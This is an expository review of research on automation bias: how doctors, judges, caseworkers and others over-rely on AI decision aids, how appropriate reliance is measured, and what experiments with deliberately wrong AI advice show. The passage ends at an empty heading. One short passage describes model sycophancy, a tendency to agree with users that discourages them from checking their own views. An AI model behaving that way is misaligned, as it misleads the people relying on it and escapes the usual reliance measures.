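# Automation bias and the loss of contextual human judgement in AI-assisted high-stakes decisions

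## What automation bias and contextual judgement are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output while giving too little weight to other information, including evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer screen. The screen showed gauges and messages from an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended responses. Six times, a message directed the student to press a button when the gauges gave no reason to press it. Skitka had told the students that the monitor was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were. On average, they still followed the monitor in 3.92 of the six conflicts, and nearly a quarter of them followed it in all six.

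The decisions of a doctor, a judge or a child protection worker have much more serious consequences than those buttons did. People in these jobs may now work with a decision aid, a system that gives them a score, a summary, a recommendation or a draft while they keep the final decision. One fear is that they will follow the aid when they should not. Another is that they will give less attention to the particular person in front of them, and to that person's circumstances, culture and feelings. People often raise both fears together, but each needs its own evidence, because a caseworker can follow a bad score after listening carefully to a family, and can reject a score for reasons unrelated to the family.

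### Commission, omission and complacency

A student who pressed the button even though the gauges contradicted the monitor made a commission error, acting on machine advice that was wrong. Skitka's students also made omission errors, missing problems because the machine did not flag them. The monitor displayed no message for six of the 100 events in the experiment. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had no monitor and had to watch the gauges themselves missed 0.18.

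Students with the monitor did better overall because most of its messages were right. They responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%, so people can defer to a machine in a particular case even when they doubt it in general.

Complacency, a related idea, means watching a machine less closely than its faults require. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention, as when a pilot who is busy steering does not look at the gauge. This leads most naturally to omission errors, whereas a commission error can also come from someone who has looked at the gauge and discounted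 it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report that researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena, and use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction has practical value, though, because reducing competing tasks may help someone who never looked at the gauge but will probably do less for someone who looked and still deferred to the machine.

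The idea began in aviation because flight computers had taken over so much of the flying by the 1990s, and Skitka already noted that nuclear plants and medical diagnosis were becoming automated too. The definition has hardly changed since. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other work with AI. Researchers disagree about why people defer to automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account based on mental shortcuts and another based on overtrust.

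The form of the advice has changed. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. They may produce three paragraphs that are mostly right, whereas a cockpit monitor gave an instruction that was either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that such models tend to state false claims in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. Models can also influence people in ways that nobody would score as an error. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the opinions the chatbot suggested.

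### How researchers measure deference

Following a machine is often the sensible thing to do, so a count of how often people follow it cannot by itself show bias. What researchers hope to see is appropriate reliance: following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to put numbers on this. Each participant decides a case alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. The researchers set aside every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, since there is no telling whether the person or the machine settled it. Two ratios describe the rest:

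- Relative AI reliance = correct switches to the advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals of the advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker scores 1 on each. Low relative self-reliance means that the person often abandons correct answers for wrong advice, which is how commission errors appear in this design.

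In an invented example, Anna, a benefits officer, makes a first yes-or-no decision on each of 20 claims, then sees a model's advice and can change her decision. In ten claims, her first decision matches the model's and both are right. In the other ten, they differ. Anna is wrong and the model right in six of these, and she switches in three, so her relative AI reliance is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. She is right and the model wrong in the other four, and she keeps her decision in only one, so her relative self-reliance is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Two colleagues, Ben and Carol, start from the same first decisions and see the same advice.

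| | Anna | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (out of 6) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct refusals (out of 4) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final decisions that match the model (out of 20) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Final decisions that are right (out of 20) | 14 | 20 | 12 |

All three officers agree with the model 80% of the time. Ben has used it perfectly. Anna has gained nothing, since she would have got 14 right alone, and Carol has done worse than she would have without it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines this agreement rate and a second simple measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. The switch fraction does not distinguish the officers either, because it is six out of ten for all three.

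In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven out of ten. The person is right 100% of the time if the three overrides (decisions that depart from what the decision aid recommended) fall on the model's three errors, but only 40% of the time if all three fall on good advice. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and overrides at random, can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, which is worse than the 70% from always following the model.

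This last result is a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They note that people with a decision aid often do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, which suggests that they rely on the machine too little. But when researchers examine the same data case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people rely on the machine too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this conflict by separating how often people side with the machine when they disagree with it from how well they choose when to do so.

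Anna sided with the model in six of their ten disagreements, and the model was right in six of those ten. If the files held some clue to the model's errors, she followed it as often as she should have, but not always in the right cases. If they held no such clue, her best policy was to follow the model every time, which would have given her 16 right answers instead of 14. In that case she relied on the model too little, even though she accepted wrong advice three times. Accepting wrong advice is therefore good evidence of automation bias only when the person had other information to check it against. Skitka's students had the gauges, which makes that experiment a clean test.

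Scores vary between studies. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 0.30 and relative self-reliance about 0.72. These people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time, but that figure is not a measure of relative self-reliance and the tasks differ, so the comparison is weak. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, which a single average would obscure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the advice, and lowered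 relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

The ratios have limits that matter for high-stakes work. They require a first decision without the machine, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no such step. Adding one can change the result through anchoring, in which a first figure or opinion influences a later judgement. Most of the scores also come from people with no professional stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay participants. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for the ratios. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for less than a fifth of the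 variation in their behaviour.

Above all, the ratios can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in such areas and may do more damage there. Much of the work that depends on context also lacks a single correct answer.

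### Contextual judgement

Contextual judgement means taking into account the particulars of a case that a general rule or model may leave out, including circumstances, culture and emotion. It is too vague to measure as a single quantity, so researchers study three narrower abilities.

The part of contextual judgement that is easiest to study is the use of case-specific facts. A case-specific fact is a relevant fact that the person can learn but that nobody gave the model. For example, a patient may mention a drug that is missing from the record, or a tenant may have a letter that never reached the file. An experimenter can plant such a fact, vary it, and see whether the final decision changes as it should. Automation bias directly affects this ability because the planted fact is the "other information" that a biased person underweights.

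Emotion recognition is the ability to tell what a speaker feels from their words, voice, face and posture. Researchers can test it by comparing a participant's reading with the speaker's own account, or by asking the speaker whether the participant seemed to understand. Cultural knowledge covers what a silence, a direct refusal or an apology is likely to mean to people from a given background. Researchers can test it with questions that members of that culture have answered.

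Someone can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A social worker may see at once that a father is angry without knowing that the question he was just asked is an insult where he grew up. Another may know the custom but fail to notice that this father does not follow it. A study that finds people neglect a fact the researchers planted therefore does not measure their empathy, and a model that passes a test of cultural knowledge may still misread the individual.

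### What a mediator does

Mediation is a voluntary process in which a neutral third party helps disputants reach their own agreement. It draws on all three abilities at once, mostly because the mediator has no power to decide the outcome. A judge can issue a binding order despite misunderstanding what a litigant cares about, but a party whose mediator misunderstands them can leave without agreeing to anything.

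Suppose two sisters have inherited a bakery, which the elder runs. The younger demands that they sell it and that she receive half the price. Mediators call this demand her position and the need behind it her interest. Part of a mediator's job is to find the interest behind the position, but people rarely volunteer their interests in front of an opponent. So the mediator may hold a caucus, a private meeting with one side. There the younger sister explains that she needs a fixed sum by the spring to pay for her son's medical treatment, and that she would hate to see the bakery close. Under the usual rule, the mediator may not repeat this to the elder sister without the younger's consent.

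Back in the joint session, the mediator has to judge what people feel and mean. The elder sister goes quiet whenever someone mentions their father, which could be grief, or resentment at having nursed him alone. When she answers a proposal with "we will think about it", she may mean it literally or, in a family where nobody refuses a relative to her face, she may mean no. The mediator usually has a few seconds to decide whether to press, wait or call another caucus.

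Suppose the mediator gives a language model the accounts and both written statements and asks for a settlement proposal. The model recommends a sale and an equal split, which is reasonable given the documents. But the mediator also knows about the treatment, and may have deliberately withheld it from the model to protect confidentiality. Gaps like this are likely to be common whenever a caucus has taken place. A loan from the business, repaid over some years, might suit both sisters better. However, there is no known correct answer to check the sale against, and the sisters may well accept it if the mediator proposes it unchanged.

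## Theories of why people defer to machine advice

A mediator who passes an AI model's proposal to two sisters unchanged may be saving effort, or may want people to blame the model if the deal fails. Both motives can be present at once, but it is useful to distinguish them because they lead to different predictions about when people will defer and what would stop them.

### Effort and attention

The oldest explanation is that following a machine saves work. Mosier and Skitka, who ran many of the early experiments, described automation bias as a shortcut people take instead of seeking out and weighing information. People can take this shortcut without believing that the machine's judgement is better than their own. If this explanation is right, people should check less of the available evidence when they have advice, and defer less when they expect to be held accountable for the result.

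Both predictions have some support. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not help.

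Attention differs from effort, since people who are working hard can still miss things. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treat attention as central to both automation bias and complacency. If they are right, people should defer more when other tasks compete for their attention, and telling them to be careful should help little, because nobody chooses to overlook something. They found that training and instructions fail to prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. However, a later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a scan for cancer, so competing tasks cannot be the whole cause. Attention might also fail when someone looks at the evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found little research on whether people who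 act on wrong advice have missed the contrary information or given it too little weight.

### Anchoring and trust

Anchoring could make people defer even if they had no opinion of the machine. A judge who would have chosen a sentence of three years might settle on five after seeing a suggestion of six. Anchoring predicts a partial pull like this more than outright copying, and it predicts the same pull whether the figure came from a machine or a colleague.

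An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, reported by Jovchevski and colleagues, bears on this last prediction. Participants saw a stranger's earlier choices in a trust game, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Anchoring cannot explain a difference between labels, although it may still matter when the advice is a number, such as a price or the length of a prison sentence.

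Trust more easily explains why people treat machine advice differently from human advice. Dijkstra and colleagues gave 84 students identical reasoning, and the students rated it as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer. People also expect a lot from machines they have never used. Dzindolet and colleagues found that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

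If earlier correct advice builds trust, people should defer more after a run of successes and less after they see a failure. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms them. But in many high-stakes jobs, errors are hard to see. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so its staff may keep trusting a model that wrongly rejects applicants.

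Skitka's results suggest that trust in computers matters most once people have the evidence in front of them, while effort matters most before then. In an early experiment where all the relevant information was easy to reach, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow a recommendation that the information contradicted. In a later experiment, the link was fairly weak. Skitka's explanation was that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to get.

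### Fluent language and responsibility

Language models give people further reasons to defer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these models imitate experts by offering citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing, which users may mistake for signs of reliability. If so, people should follow a wrong answer more often when it is worded confidently. Users may also defer because they think the model has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that people who attribute knowledge or intelligence to an AI system rely on it more, though that evidence does not establish which causes which.

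Ibrahim and colleagues also warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic model would discourage people from checking views they already hold. The measures of appropriate reliance described earlier would not detect this, because they exclude cases where a person's initial judgement matches the model's advice.

Some people follow a machine's advice to protect themselves, even when they do not trust it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many doubted that tools for predicting reoffending were reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues also write that doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, risk being seen as overprescribers and even losing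 their licence.

If people defer to machine advice to avoid responsibility, their deference should depend on who gets the blame, and better evidence about the model's errors should change it little. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this kind of deference as automation bias, because it comes from institutional incentives rather than misplaced trust. The distinction is sensible, but no one could draw it from a record of decisions alone.

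### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a third system, the reasoning an AI does outside a person's head. They call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

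The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a faulty answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%.

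The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm. People without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who copied the tempting answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Shaw and Nave also recorded only people's answers, not their reasoning. When they pooled the experiments, they counted any wrong answer taken from the chatbot as surrender, even if the person may have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake.

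Their later experiments help test the other explanations. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed faulty advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. If people defer to save effort, the deadline should have made them defer more. In another experiment, participants who were paid for correct answers and told at once whether each answer was right rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. The money may have made them try harder, or the feedback may have reduced their trust, but the design cannot separate the two. Even these participants got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle where they had no chatbot.

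People who don't know the answer to a question can also decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. Unrequested advice had much the same effect. Saving effort is a poor explanation for this, since "I don't know" was the easiest answer to give.

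Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that it was. In some experiments they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to gain by answering whenever their chance of being right was above 50%, and someone who thought the AI was right most of the time would have been correct to use its answer. The experiments are strong evidence that people trust such advice too much, but weaker evidence that they stop thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, because the external system may be the better judge.

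### The Delft argument

Jovchevski and colleagues think it matters morally whether a person looked at the contrary evidence. A person who follows a machine without consulting readily available evidence shows weak automation bias, while one who has attended to that evidence and still follows the machine shows strong automation bias. The evidence must be practical to consult, so an analyst whose employer allows only seconds for each case may make the same error without being biased.

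They regard weak automation bias as negligence, and it resembles what happened to the medical students. Their example of the strong kind is a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both warning signs. The radiologist judges that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient anyway, believing that the system knows better.

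The argument that this deference breaches a duty starts from the reason for keeping a person involved. In the debate about autonomous weapons, some philosophers hold that a machine should not decide to kill because it cannot appreciate the worth of a human life. A human is supposed to bring that moral concern to the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean that the person must answer to the people affected, and so must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the case. The radiologist can only reply that the system has usually been right, which is a fact about the system, not the patient. They conclude that such a person has failed to exercise the judgement the role exists to provide, and they find the resulting error more troubling than the same error from a machine openly authorised to decide.

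It is unclear how often this happens. The main example Jovchevski and colleagues give is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts dropped their own assessment and adopted the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But if switching were equally likely to help or harm, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The experts may also have had the same reasons for switching in the 29 cases as in the 38, so an error alone does not show that it was unreasonable to defer. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent, which again counts against the theory that people defer mainly to save effort.

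Jovchevski and colleagues answer a version of the objection that people who are unsure of themselves may sensibly prefer the machine's view. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income will repay. A model rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the model's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but follows the model because it has usually been accurate. This looks like bias because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the model in this case. A pathologist who merely disagrees with the AI may have no such reason. Klingbeil's trust game is better evidence of bias than the pathology figures, since an AI label led people to act against a judgement they had just formed from the stranger's record.

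A patient might also accept the system's reliability as a good reason for following it. If the system is right about nine nodules in ten and the radiologist about seven, following the system can show more concern for the patient than overriding it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational when a system is much better than people at something they cannot check, and that a person may still follow the machine after reflecting. They therefore argue for a duty to weigh the contrary evidence, but not always to act on it. This duty is hard to reject, but it leaves open how often someone who has weighed the evidence should override the machine, which matters because poor human judgement can harm patients and applicants.

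### The case for following the rule

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic reason to expect people to exercise their judgement badly. In 1954 he compared clinical prediction, where an expert forms an overall judgement, with statistical prediction, where a fixed formula combines the data. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 summary that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

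The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting a person's behaviour from group statistics because every person is unique. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, since he may have some quality that makes reoffending certain or impossible. But an expert can take that quality into account only if he knows what it is. Otherwise the group figure is still the best guide, and an expert who departs from it because people are unique will be wrong more often.

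Bishop and Trout's "Golden Rule", in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, holds that when a formula and an expert use the same evidence to make social predictions, the formula is at least as reliable and typically more so. An expert who reads the same file as the model and overrides it on a general impression should therefore expect to lose accuracy. On this view, much of what looks like independent judgement is noise, and a radiologist's deference to the model may be the better habit. The rule does not apply, however, when the expert knows something that the formula was not given.

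Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, in what is now called the broken-leg exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and a friend learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, so the friend should disregard its prediction. The exception covers only facts that, like this one, are easy to verify and nearly decisive. The formula also leaves out an impression that the professor seemed out of sorts at lunch, but that impression is vague and only weakly related to whether he will go to the cinema. Meehl worried that experts would treat too many such impressions as broken legs.

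Meehl's work also suggests an alternative to overriding the formula. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd credit him with separating gathering data from combining it. An expert may be the only one who can notice that a patient is frightened, but a formula may still be a better way to weigh that fact. If a useful fact comes up often, it makes more sense to add it to the formula than to rely on each expert to correct for it.

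### Choosing which cases to override

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and the reviewer knows a telling fact about the case in 50 of the 100 errors. The number of correct final decisions depends on what the reviewer does.

| What the reviewer does | Cases overridden | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides only in the 50 cases with a telling fact | 50 | 950 |
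| Overrides 200 cases at random and is right in 80% of them | 200 | 880 |
| Overrides the 50 cases with a telling fact and 50 that the model had right | 100 | 900 |

In the random case, the reviewer gets 160 of the 200 right, and the model gets 720 of the remaining 800. The total is 20 lower than if the reviewer had done nothing, even though someone who is right 80% of the time may be very good at the job. The change in the number of right decisions is:

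Change = cases overridden × (reviewer's accuracy in those cases − model's accuracy in those cases)

For the random overrides, this is 200 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −20. For the 50 cases with a telling fact, it is 50 × (1 − 0) = 50, because the model is wrong in all of them.

The last row of the table shows how easily the gain disappears. Each override of a correct decision cancels one successful correction, so overriding helps only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Before the reviewer learns anything else, the odds are nine to one that the model is right. A fact reverses those odds only if it is more than nine times as common among the model's errors as among its correct decisions. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose the reviewer overrides whenever an applicant seems nervous, and that this is true in 50 of the 100 errors and 300 of the 900 correct decisions.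 Nervousness is then a real sign of error, 1.5 times as common among the errors, but overriding because of it every time would leave only 650 decisions right.

The example also helps test the Delft argument. A reviewer who always follows the model ignores an important fact in 50 cases, and the people in those cases have good reason to complain. Overriding at random would make the reviewer independent, but 20 more people would get the wrong decision. The reviewer's judgement is valuable for choosing which cases to override.

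The case for following the model also depends on a record of right and wrong decisions, which the bakery mediator does not have. The younger sister's need to pay for her son's treatment is much like a broken leg, an unusual fact that can justify overriding a model's prediction.

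## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

The simplest way to test whether people reject a machine's bad advice is to plant errors in its output and count how many of the errors people repeat. Many experiments of this kind test doctors, partly because researchers can choose cases whose correct diagnosis they already know.

### Radiologists and false suggestions

The usual benchmark is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. They made its first ten suggestions correct, so that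 the radiologists would find it credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

Inexperienced readers categorised 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Accuracy rose with experience, but even the very experienced readers chose the wrong category for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

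These falls are probably larger than the harm done by wrong advice. No one rated the images without a suggestion, so the figures compare wrong advice with right advice, which may have helped the readers do better than they would have alone.

Two smaller studies include an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false markings as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The result for very experienced readers is more encouraging than the mammography figures, but 30 ratings are too few to show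 that experience prevents automation bias.

The other study, which Sánchez also reviews, concerned omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the image was clear. The loss is large, but the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

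### Doctors with a language model

A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it again. Checking a written diagnosis is harder because, according to Sánchez, it takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, even doctors who know that language models make mistakes may find them hard to catch.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians marked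 the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to, and gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so these averages probably understate the drop in performance on those cases.

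Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups did, so the errors do not seem to have discouraged the second group from looking. Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and participants might have done even worse without it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge would make similarly trained doctors warier.

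Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without the model, so they could not separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included one. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a diagnostic assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses in real time. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor did not see its suggestions.

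The researchers chose cases so difficult that, without any planted errors, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' own first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it, and still did in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they could not.

A baseline matters because a hard case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way, so much of what looks like deference may be coincidence. In the Madrid study, after adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching errors by 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result is compatible with a large effect or none. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, uses no such baseline and counts any answer that matches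 the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Under that rule, the Madrid doctors would have shown automation bias in 40.4% of cases where they had seen no advice.

The assistant also improved diagnosis. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The share of all consultations in which their first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion was about 13 points higher with the assistant (52.1% against 39.2%). The share in which it matched an incorrect suggestion was about five points higher (20.7% against 15.8%). Following the assistant may therefore have helped these doctors more than it misled them. The benefit is likely to be smaller in ordinary practice, because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, the company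 that makes the assistant.

The assistant's benefit seemed to depend on how hard the case was. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. This pattern is plausible, but the analysis cannot establish it, because Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how well doctors had done without the assistant. If those doctors were lucky on a case, it looked easy, and the assisted doctors were then likely to do worse on it by chance alone.

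### The same advice under a different label

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so trials like the one in Pakistan do not isolate deference to machines. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague may also get the case wrong. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

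*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short description, and advice that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

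Wrong advice did as much damage whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed it.

This result supports the objection, but results from other experiments are mixed. In Klingbeil's trust game, described earlier, advice to cooperate had a large effect when it was labelled as coming from an AI and no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some doctors read that the result came from an AI prediction, and others that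 it came from a dipstick, a paper strip commonly used to test for these infections. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

People can give a machine's advice too little weight on average and still misinterpret it. The doctors who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not, and the researchers link this and similar mistakes to an increase in antibiotic prescribing.

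*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) says it is unsettled whether the source of advice matters, and also cites Madhavan and Wiegmann's finding that people penalised machine experts more than human ones for the same error rate. The experiments probably disagree partly because they compare the machine with different things. An AI label may seem more credible beside a stranger's advice than beside a radiologist's opinion, which carries authority in a hospital, or a dipstick test, which doctors have used for years.

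The objection is more about what causes the errors than whether they occur. Someone can show automation bias even if they would have deferred to a colleague in the same way. But the cause affects the remedy. If people defer because they overrate computers, teaching them about the errors computers make should help. If any opinion would have swayed them, having them form their own view before they see the advice may help more.

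### Harsh and lenient marks in Greece

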